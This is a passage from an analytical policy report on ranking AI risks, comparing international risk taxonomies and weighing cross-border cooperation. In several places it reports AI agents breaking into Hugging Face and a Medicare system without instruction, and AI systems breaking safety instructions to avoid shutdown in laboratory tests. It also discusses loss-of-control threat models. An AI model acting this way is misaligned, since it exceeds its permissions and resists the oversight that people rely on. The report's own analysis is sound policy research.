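Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% mean chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more.

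The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe are also wide, running from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. These intervals measure how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far such experts might be wrong.

The effect of mitigation is more informative, especially for competition between developers, where the estimated chance of catastrophe falls by more than half. One panellist thought that developers could reduce this competition by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a high initial estimate has more room to fall. They also kept the description of mitigation brief to avoid steering the experts, so each expert may have imagined a different set of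 policies, and a finance ministry can't use the results to choose one.

The experts also rated seven groups for vulnerability and responsibility. AI users and people affected by AI decisions got median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 went mostly to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Information, national security and finance ranked as the most vulnerable economic sectors.

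It is unsurprising that the public is exposed and that developers and governments should act. The responsibility rating is less useful than it looks, because it combines an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. For example, California's regulator and Kenya's are both governance actors, but only California's has direct authority over the many developers based in California. One panellist objected that holding regulators responsible for AI risks is like holding judges responsible for crimes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements are largely about values, so better data would not resolve them.

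### Who the experts were

The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore it. Participants rated only their own subjects, so a specialist in cyberattacks helped set the figure for cyberattacks but perhaps not the one for job losses.

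Of the 211 experts whose region the paper gives, 79% were in North America or Europe. Seventeen were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. The researchers suggest reweighting future samples, but two people can't represent a continent, however their answers are weighted. An African government would learn more by asking 30 of its own specialists the same questions.

The panel also includes people who write the lists. The paper has 188 authors, many of whom took part as experts. They include Rokas Gipiškis, whose taxonomy covers more of the MIT subdomains than any other in the 2025 collection, and Simon Mylius, who developed the MIT incident tracker and one of the severity scales the researchers adapted. If the ranking agrees with their earlier work, that is not independent confirmation.

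Subject experts are also not necessarily good forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records did. In forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, though the threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths. The researchers reply that their panel's figures are consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that would make 10% consistent with 1%.

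Only nine of the 227 experts with a recorded employer type worked for a frontier AI company. The others had to judge dangerous capabilities mainly from what companies had published, and the nine may not have been free to share what they knew. Experts can learn from one another's reasoning over repeated rounds, but they can't learn test results that nobody on the panel has seen. The last round ended eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An expert who learned of that breach might now give a higher figure for dangerous capabilities, or a lower one if they had expected worse.

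### Means, medians and sums

The study's headline probabilities are means, and a few high answers can raise a mean a long way. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a risk will cause a catastrophe. Nine answer 1% and one answers 91%:

mean = (9 × 1% + 91%) / 10 = 10%

The median, the middle answer when all ten are in order, is 1%. Using the mean would add this risk to the 18 that reach 10%, although nine of the ten experts consider a catastrophe very unlikely. If the tenth expert answered 81% instead, the mean would be 9% and the risk would drop off the list.

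The real answers also varied widely. One panellist put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's mean was about 14%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of the extreme outcomes. This variation affects the mean more when the group is small. With 34 raters, one person moving from 0% to 100% raises the mean by about three points. In the mitigation scenario, environmental harm is only two points above the 10% line.

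This doesn't make the median the right answer, because the tenth expert may have seen evidence that the other nine have not. An official calculating expected harm should give that possibility some weight, but the median would be the same whether the tenth expert answered 2% or 91%. It is best to publish both the mean and the median and, where they are far apart, to ask the outliers for their reasons. The researchers have put their data online, so a ministry can calculate the medians itself.

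The notes to MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart of the results, describe the bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". This is misleading because the experts gave probabilities instead of choosing one level. A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which every expert answered 21.5%, or from one in which about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out.

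Adding the probabilities together would also be misleading. According to the paper, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a sum would count the same catastrophe twice. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% probability, the sum would be 180%, which is impossible. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if all 18 figures described the same one, and 85% if they described independent ones. The panel did not estimate how the risks are related, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one figure.

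A press release from the University of Queensland (2026) nevertheless reports that the experts put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI at "at least" 10%. The wording is defensible, but readers could easily take 10% as the panel's overall estimate, and the panel never gave one. If the ratings are consistent, an overall estimate would have to be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

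In the study's press release on GlobeNewswire, Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. Those industries have long records of failures to draw on, while the panel's figures are opinions about things that mostly haven't happened. Even a tenth of the panel's estimate would still be alarming if it referred to a million deaths, but less so if it referred to $100 billion lost to scams, and the survey doesn't separate the two. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery says more modestly that the study identifies what experts think is "worth paying attention to now" and does not predict what will happen.

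### Four rules, two orders

Even with perfect estimates, officials would have to choose what to rank by. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, favours expected harm, which is severity weighted by probability. Officials could instead rank by the worst possible outcome, the strength of the evidence, or how much action would help. Two of the 24 risks change places depending on the rule: false information, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about warfarin, and AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes.

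| Rule | False information | AI pursuing its own goals | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, using mean severity | 3.44, in the top five | Outside the top five | False information |
| Worst case, using the chance of catastrophe | 12.8% | About 17% | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Strength of evidence | Many recorded cases | Few precedents when the experts answered | False information |
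| Effect of action, using the fall under mitigation | Not among the largest falls | 8 points, among the largest | AI pursuing its own goals |

Mean severity is a poor measure of expected harm because the levels are not evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. But the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing over a million. AI pursuing its own goals would probably also rank first by expected deaths.

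The chance of catastrophe is also an imperfect guide to the worst case, because level 5 covers both a million deaths and human extinction. A strict worst-case rule would ignore probability. It could be useful for emergency planning, but a budget based on it would go entirely to the risk that people could describe in the most frightening terms.

Ranking risks by evidence protects the public from costly rules against imaginary dangers. But it also ranks harms higher when they are easy to observe, and it rewards companies for keeping incidents secret. In November 2025, an official who ranked risks this way would have had little reason to prepare for AI agents breaking into government websites, yet several cases were known by autumn 2026.

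A ministry with a limited budget most needs to know what effect its actions would have, but the researchers did not ask about the cost or effectiveness of particular measures. TechTarget argues that governments respond faster to security threats than to unfairness, job losses or concentrated power. The study gives this some support, since three of the five risks that stay above 10% after mitigation are social or environmental. But a high remaining risk does not by itself justify spending more, because it may mean that the available measures don't work.

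A risk can also rank lower because the severity scale leaves out the harm it causes. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts could pick three top concerns from the full list, but 20th by severity. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers mental health or lost skills, so an expert worried about pharmacists who can no longer spot a dangerous prescription had nowhere obvious to record that concern.

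How risks should be ranked depends on the decision being made. A government planning for emergencies should give most weight to the worst case, while one that wants to ban a product should require stronger evidence. A government setting this year's budget should compare what each measure would achieve for its cost. Voice-cloning scams would probably rank low by worst case, but requiring banks to hold suspicious payments for a day could still be among the best uses of the money.

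## Do the risk lists of international bodies agree?

Governments can rank risks together only if their lists contain the same risks. Four prominent lists, two from international scientific bodies, one from the European Union and one from China, mostly cover the same risks, but they group them differently and sometimes use the same word for different things.

### Four lists, written for different purposes

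Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* to give governments a shared summary of the science. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts but did not control the text. The countries named as nominating advisers include China but not the United States. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition covered. A reader who compared the two editions without knowing that the scope had narrowed might think those dangers had passed.

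The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and come from countries as different as China, the United States, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They divided their preliminary report of July 2026 into seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture
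- economic implications
- security, systems and environmental implications
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

These are subject areas rather than kinds of harm, and they cover benefits as well as risks. A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl, for example, could belong under human rights or child safety. The panel also chose to discuss only some of the most pressing risks, so a risk's absence is weak evidence that the members thought it unimportant.

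The EU's Code of Practice has a narrower purpose. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 to help developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more discretion in identifying these. Each listed risk adds work for companies, which is a reason to keep the list short.

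China's cybersecurity authorities released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It sorts risks by where they come from. Some are inherent in the technology, such as flawed data or algorithms, and others come from how people apply it. A third group, "derivative" risks, covers wider effects on society, the environment and ethics.

Agreement between the two scientific reports is less significant than it appears, because some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the first report.

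### Four risks in four lists

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. The UN panel's summary mentions all four risks below without assigning them to domains, so for each one the crosswalk gives the domain whose title fits best.

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | EU Code of Practice | China's Framework 2.0 |
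|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Management, governance and reliability | Named systemic risk | Derivative risks (ethics) |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Malicious use | Security, systems and environment | Named systemic risk | Application risks |
| Sexual imagery made without consent | Malicious use | Human rights, or child safety | Not named | Probably application risks (content) |
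| Job loss | Systemic risks | Economic implications | Not named | Derivative risks (society) |

The EU Code is the only list that leaves out two of the four harms, sexual imagery and job loss. A signatory could still identify either as a further systemic risk, but it doesn't have to assume from the start that either is one. The Code helps companies comply with only one part of one law, so the omission doesn't mean that the EU ignores these harms.

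The lists agree most closely on cyberattacks, in substance as well as in labels. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations, and the UN panel also finds documented cases. But the agreement is based on the assumption that a person attacks with AI's help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had told them to, so "malicious use" fits badly. "Loss of control" doesn't fit well either, because Bengio and colleagues reserve it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and Hugging Face stopped the agents. Officials using these categories would have trouble classifying one of the year's best-known incidents. The problem is smaller under the EU Code, since a signatory has to assess both risks anyway.

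Loss of control is in all four lists, but how a list classifies it affects who deals with it and when. Calling it a malfunction suggests that engineers should test for it now, while calling it an ethical side effect of AI's spread suggests that a committee can take it up later. The two scientific reports also seem to disagree about how close it is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. In July the UN panel wrote that evidence was accumulating of agents violating their instructions, and that in laboratory tests AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Both can be right, because an agent can disobey and still be easy to switch off.

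The lists emphasise different features of the harm from sexual imagery. Bengio and colleagues group it with scams and blackmail, which suggests a role for the police. The UN panel emphasises that it disproportionately harms women and children, which suggests a role for human rights bodies and child protection services. A victim may need help from all of these, but a government that sends only its cybercrime unit to an international meeting will probably hear about only part of the problem.

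Job loss is hard to compare across the lists, even where the categories match, because economists disagree about it. Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. The UN panel is more concerned with distribution, and warns that without investment in skills and institutions, AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. One government could reasonably decide to track the unemployment rate, and another to track wages' share of national income.

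### The same word for different risks

Bengio and colleagues define "systemic" differently from EU law, which produces the sharpest contradiction in the crosswalk. Of the four risks above, Bengio and colleagues class only job loss as systemic, because it results from AI's widespread use. The EU Code applies the term to loss of control and cyberattacks, so none of the four risks is systemic under both definitions.

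The meaning of "safety" varies with language as well as law. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese framework for AI safety can naturally include cybersecurity, illegal content and national security. A British official might use "safety" for accidents and dangerous capabilities, and "security" for attacks. If Chinese and British officials agree to hold talks on AI safety, they should list the subjects in both languages before they set a date.

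Framework 2.0 uses "loss of control" both for AI that escapes human control and for the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The second danger is that people obtain knowledge they should not have, and Bengio and colleagues would put the biological and chemical part of it under malicious use.

### What a partial match loses

Suppose one country follows Bengio and colleagues and counts 300 scams and 200 cases of sexual imagery in a single category for AI-generated content and crime. A second country counts its 200 cases of sexual imagery under human rights, along with 50 cases of unlawful surveillance. A crosswalk links the two categories because both contain sexual imagery. Comparing their totals, 500 and 250, makes the problem look twice as bad in the first country, even though both countries have 200 cases of sexual imagery, the only harm the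 categories share.

A chain of crosswalks misplaces more entries than a single crosswalk. If 80% of entries are categorised correctly when list A is translated into list B, and 80% of those remain correct when B is translated into C, only 64% will be in the right category in C. Each country should therefore keep the original description of every case, so that analysts can work from it instead of from an earlier translation.

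It also helps to record the type of each match. SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a widely used web standard for vocabularies, lets people mark two concepts as an exact or close match, or one as broader or narrower than the other. "Labour market impacts" is narrower than "economic implications", so a computer can safely move a case from the first to the second, but not the other way around, because a case in the second may not concern jobs.

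*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two vocabularies that computers can process. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines categories for an AI system, its purpose, the source of a risk, the consequence and the eventual impact, along with the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies terms for those categories, drawn from the EU's AI Act and international standards.

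An AIRO record of the man who bled because a chatbot wrongly told him he could combine warfarin and ibuprofen could list an unreliable model as the source of the risk, taking the two drugs together as the consequence, and injury as the impact. A ministry that classifies by defect and another that classifies by injury could then both find that record.

Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the MIT taxonomy, which contains 1,725 risks, is available only as a spreadsheet. A program can read the words in it, but the spreadsheet doesn't formally define how the categories relate. The two vocabularies improve on this. They are now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium maintains, so people who already document data protection can use the same terms for AI.

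The vocabularies have limits for international use. Golpayegani and colleagues designed them for AI systems with a particular purpose, because the AI Act has a separate risk management process for general-purpose models, which includes the four risks in the EU Code. The vocabularies also follow European law closely, and the team worked through seven versions of the Act while legislators were negotiating it. A Chinese or Kenyan ministry would need to add its own terms. Someone who has read both documents would also have to decide whether "loss of control" means the same thing in Beijing and Brussels, because software can record that decision but can't make it.

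### Which risks laws and policies mention

A risk can be on every scientific list and still hardly appear in legislation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's April 2026 update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, covers over 1,000 laws, policies, standards and similar documents from AGORA, an archive maintained by the Georgetown research group CSET. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the current findings use a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026, and most of the documents are American.

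Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, read each document and scored how well it covered each of the 24 MIT subdomains. A score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a brief mention, and 3 requires a description of specific measures, usually at least a paragraph long. The team chose this model after comparing several with human experts on six documents. That test could rule out a very poor model, but six documents are too few to show how well the chosen model handles a Korean standard or a 300-page defence bill.

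The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds the widest coverage for security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The fewest documents cover AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human effort, concentration of power and environmental harm. The first three of these were also the least covered in an earlier run, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* summarises. Both runs used the same method and could share its errors, so this consistency is only mildly reassuring.

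Governance failure's place in the top five is especially doubtful, because the model tends to find coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance, as nearly every policy document does. An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model applied the category so poorly that nobody should rely on its ranking. The model is now instructed to count a document only if it explains how governance might fail, but a systematic check of the results is still under way.

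*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Its counts can supply a rough fifth column for the crosswalk.

| Risk | Nearest MIT subdomain | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
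| AI-assisted cyberattack | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Sexual imagery made without consent | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Job loss | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |

Sexual imagery seems to receive the most attention, but this count, too, only partly matches the risk. The MIT team's fraud subdomain includes humiliating or sexual imagery, so the count combines bills about deepfake pornography with bills about scam calls. The figure for cyberattacks is similarly broad because it includes weapons. By comparison, 332 of the documents (49%) mention security vulnerabilities in AI systems themselves.

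The counts measure how much attention the documents give each risk, rather than how well the law protects people from it. The federal documents include proposals that never became law, and AGORA usually leaves out laws that are not specific to AI. For example, using a cloned voice to steal $8,000 is fraud under laws much older than the software. Low coverage is more worrying where no older law applies. There is little general law on how AI agents from different companies should behave towards one another, and only nine of the 684 documents mention the risk from such interactions.

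Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the expert survey behind the MIT risk ranking. The experts gave finance and insurance the highest median vulnerability score, 5 out of 5, for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that mention fraud also mention the financial sector. The researchers acknowledge that banks are heavily regulated in other ways, but a federal agency working on voice-cloning fraud should still check whether those older rules let a bank hold a suspicious payment.

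### Comparing countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI. It scores them on 22 indicators in six dimensions, such as institutions and technical evaluation, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and a Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher led the work.

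Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries, at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Even with a perfect crosswalk, most governments in the sample would have few reports to exchange. The writers ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking, which is sensible because a country with a confidential reporting system could score badly if outsiders can't easily see its arrangements.

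The report also uses its own five risk areas rather than those of China's official framework. It places loss of control under catastrophic and existential risks, and effects on employment under "social cognition and structural risks". A cyberattack on a power grid could fall under misuse or critical systems. The report excludes military uses, so two countries with similar scores might differ greatly in how they use AI in war.

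*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the legal force of AI policies in twenty "middle powers". It finds that these jurisdictions are converging on the subjects they govern but diverging in almost everything else. Only the European Union has binding, general AI rules in all four areas the study examines. Japan and Kenya also have general policies in all four, but none are binding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Nairobi hospital's computer systems, Kenya could point to a policy on the subject but might have no AI law under which to demand the company's logs.

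### Would a severity scale work?

Governments that can't agree on categories might still agree on how severe an event was. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) looks to other fields for lessons and proposes a system centred on the United Nations. An obvious model for rating events is nuclear power's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. National authorities rate events in their own countries.

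INES rates events by their effects on people and the environment, by damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and by the failure of safety measures. An event that hurts nobody can still get a rating if too many safeguards failed. This feature would suit AI particularly well. On an AI version of INES, the Medicare breach could have received a rating for the failure to contain the agent, even though it injured nobody.

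But nuclear regulators have evidence that AI regulators lack, because radiation crosses borders and anyone with a detector can measure it. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. No instrument in Canberra detected the Medicare breach, so regulators would have had nothing to rate until OpenAI sent its email.

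A government that knows of an event may still not know enough to choose a severity level. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and a month after the earthquake at 7, even though its officials had legal authority over the plant. The uncertainty can be just as wide with AI. In the fault tree for voice-cloning fraud, an outsider's estimates of the losses ran from $8,000 to $40 million, nearly four levels on a scale where each level is ten times worse than the last. The developer's figure narrowed the range to two levels.

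The findings of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggest that this situation is common. The panel reports that the existing tools for governing AI are concentrated among a few corporations and that their effectiveness in practice is rarely measured. Institutions that could assess risks independently are still at an early stage, and most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. An international scale would not change this. If developers supplied the facts and expected a high rating to bring penalties, they would have reason to describe a level 4 event as a level 3, and few governments could prove them wrong.

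A scale can also rate only distinct events. It could rate a break-in, and perhaps a large release of sexual deepfakes, but not the slow loss of translators' jobs, which doesn't happen on a single day. And because it rates past events, it can't rank dangers that have not yet occurred, which is the purpose of a list of risks.

A severity scale could work for harms that victims can measure themselves, such as stolen money or a hospital that has to close. Where the developer holds the facts, the scale should have two ratings. The country where the harm happened would rate the damage, and a regulator with access to the developer's logs would rate the failure of the safeguards. Australia could have published the first rating for the Medicare breach within days of the email and marked the second as "not yet known". Other governments would then have known which records to ask for.

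## Which risks are suited to international cooperation?

Not all risks, even severe ones, need several states to act together. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes four tests for identifying those that do. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, was one of several research groups behind the report.

### Four reasons to cooperate

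The first reason to cooperate on a risk is that its harm crosses borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such harm is inherent in AI because its supply chains and data networks span many countries. But a product can cross a border without its harm doing so. If a Kenyan employer uses American software that unfairly rejects applicants, Kenya can regulate the employer. Kenya may have no one in its jurisdiction to hold responsible, however, if an attacker abroad uses American software to shut down a Kenyan hospital.

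Companies may also move to escape strict rules. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* warns that poorly coordinated rules could lead to a race to the bottom. The danger is smaller when a country applies its rules to systems sold there, because a company that relocates must still follow them to sell in that country. It is greater when a company only uses a system internally, because it can run the system wherever the rules are weakest.

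A third reason is that governments differ in their capacity to deal with AI. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said in July that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety auditing and standard-setting (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Such gaps can hurt other countries too, for example if scammers operate from a place where the police can't trace them.

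Finally, countries may need compatible standards. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical protocols alongside laws, points out that one system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer has to pay for duplicate assessments. It also warns that standards can shut out small firms and firms from the Global South, so it calls for standards that are open and cheap to adopt.

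Dennis and colleagues applied these tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international cooperation in five: overseeing companies that provide computing power, tracing where content came from, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and setting protocols for risk management. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias.

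### Four risks put to the tests

A ministry that starts from a list of risks has to apply the tests itself. The judgements below about four examples are this report's own, not findings by Dennis and colleagues.

| | AI-assisted cyberattack | Loss of control | Discrimination in hiring | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm cross borders? | Often | It could, on a large scale | Seldom | Partly, through outsourcing |
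| Can firms move to escape rules? | Yes, and attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards | Yes, especially with internal systems | Not easily, because the employer stays | To some extent |
| Is states' capacity uneven? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do states need compatible standards? | Yes, for tests and incident reports | Yes, for tests and for defining an incident | Some, for audits | Mainly for statistics |
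| **Case for cooperation** | Strong | Strong, if the danger is real | Weak, except for shared audits | Mixed |
| Evidence needed | How much models help attackers; where attacks come from | Results of internal tests; records of near misses | How similar applicants from different groups fare | Jobs and wages by occupation; which firms use AI |
| Is it public? | Partly; developers hold the usage logs | Mostly not | Partly; outsiders can send matched applications, but employers hold the full records | Job figures often are; firms' use of AI seldom is |

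All four risks pass the capacity test, so the test doesn't help in choosing between them. It is more useful for deciding what kind of cooperation to seek. For example, a labour ministry that can't audit hiring software needs trained auditors more than a treaty.

Whether the risks of AI hiring tools are suited to international cooperation also depends on whether countries share vendors. If one vendor supplied employers in 50 countries, a flaw in its software could cause applicants to be rejected in all of them. Suppose a full audit costs $200,000. Fifty separate audits would cost $10 million, while one shared audit with a $20,000 local check in each country would cost $1.2 million. The countries could share the audit and keep their own discrimination laws.

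Developers hold most of the evidence that could change the judgement about whether loss of control needs international cooperation. If near misses turned out to be rare and easy to contain, national rules might be enough. A foreign government can't find this out for itself, whereas it can learn a good deal about job loss from its own labour surveys. Less is known about how risks vary between regions, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Some harms may look national only because nobody has compared cases across borders.

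### What coordination costs

A risk that passes the tests may still not be worth a treaty. Dennis and colleagues call international cooperation complex and costly. States that coordinate give up some sovereignty, have less room to experiment with different rules, and may spend years negotiating. These drawbacks vary a great deal across the four risks.

Countries give up the most sovereignty when they cooperate on risks where their values differ. A treaty on AI in hiring would have to specify which groups deserve protection, and many governments would resent foreigners deciding that. A state that promises to warn another country about a security breach gives up much less, since it loses only the freedom to keep quiet.

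Experimentation is most useful when nobody knows what works, as with policies for workers who lose their jobs. Suppose ten countries are choosing among policies that each have an independent 20% chance of succeeding. If they all adopt the same policy, the chance of success is 20%, but if each tries a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and the other countries can then copy it. But experiments in managing loss of control of AI could hurt everyone. If each country's approach had an independent 2% chance of causing a global disaster, ten different approaches would together have an 18% chance of causing one.

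Slow negotiation is a particular problem for rules with technical details, such as a limit on computing power, because the technology may change before states sign. Rules about who must contact whom should last longer. States can also save time by building on existing agreements. For cross-border misuse of AI, the World Internet Conference proposes standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence, and cites the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a model. In this respect, cyberattacks are better suited to cooperation than loss of control, for which no comparable agreement exists.

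### What rivals can work on safely

Rivals also risk helping the other side when they work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of technical work by how much cooperating on each would expose a country to four dangers.

| Area | Makes AI everywhere more capable | Helps the rival catch up or get ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
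|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or data centres | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: testing what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

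Verification suits international cooperation because it mostly involves confirming a claim. Suppose a country says that it used no more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Its rival does not need to see the model to check this, and learning the amount does not help anyone build a better one. The two sides can agree beforehand exactly what the check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over and photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

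Developing the checks together also helps because neither side would trust a device the other had built alone. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice how the owner protects the building. A rival could also hide a flaw in the checking software and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people who find flaws in it. They also say that some of the necessary technology is immature. Methods that prove mathematically how software will behave are not yet adequate for language models, and secure ways to verify the use of computing power are at an early stage.

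Protocols are even safer than verification because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies often use standard-setting to promote their own interests. Evaluations are riskier because testers may need to know a power grid's weaknesses to test whether a model can attack it, and the techniques that bring out a model's best performance in a test can also help a rival improve its own models.

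Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, without a scoring formula. None of them lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese experts might rate the same work differently. They set out to compare the dangers of cooperation, not its benefits, so a "minimal" rating means that an activity is fairly safe but not necessarily worth doing.

The four areas are kinds of work rather than risks, and cooperating on the same risk can be safe or dangerous depending on the work involved. American and Chinese officials could agree on a format for reporting AI-assisted cyberattacks without revealing much, but they would have far more to lose by jointly testing which models can break into their power stations.

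### Do the United States and China fear the same things?

Rivals also need to agree that a risk is worth discussing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, claims that the major powers are beginning to agree on four:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
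- help with making biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably predict or control

The piece cites laws, draft bills, company frameworks and official remarks from several countries, and it draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It describes no method for choosing these documents or looking for disagreement. A search for risks that both sides mention will find some overlap even if the two governments have very different priorities. A better study would choose documents by a fixed rule, have people who read both languages code them, and report the risks that only one side mentions.

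Although one of its headings describes all four risks as undisputed, the piece calls the fourth the "most debated", and the history of the talks supports that description. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, based on four attendees' accounts, that the Chinese delegation at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

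By May 2026 the US and Chinese governments were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that people in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon. The two sides quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. This suggests they share a fear of cyberattacks more than a fear of AI escaping human control. China's official framework lists loss of control, but few of the US federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention AI pursuing its own goals.

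Even where the United States and China name the same risk, they may want different responses to it. GCSP calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement. Its American example is a June 2026 executive order for a voluntary scheme, focused on cybersecurity, in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model. One of its Chinese examples is a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, which requires tests for extreme risks but is not a law. Both documents provide for testing, but neither specifies whether one government would let the other see the results.

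### The incident channel

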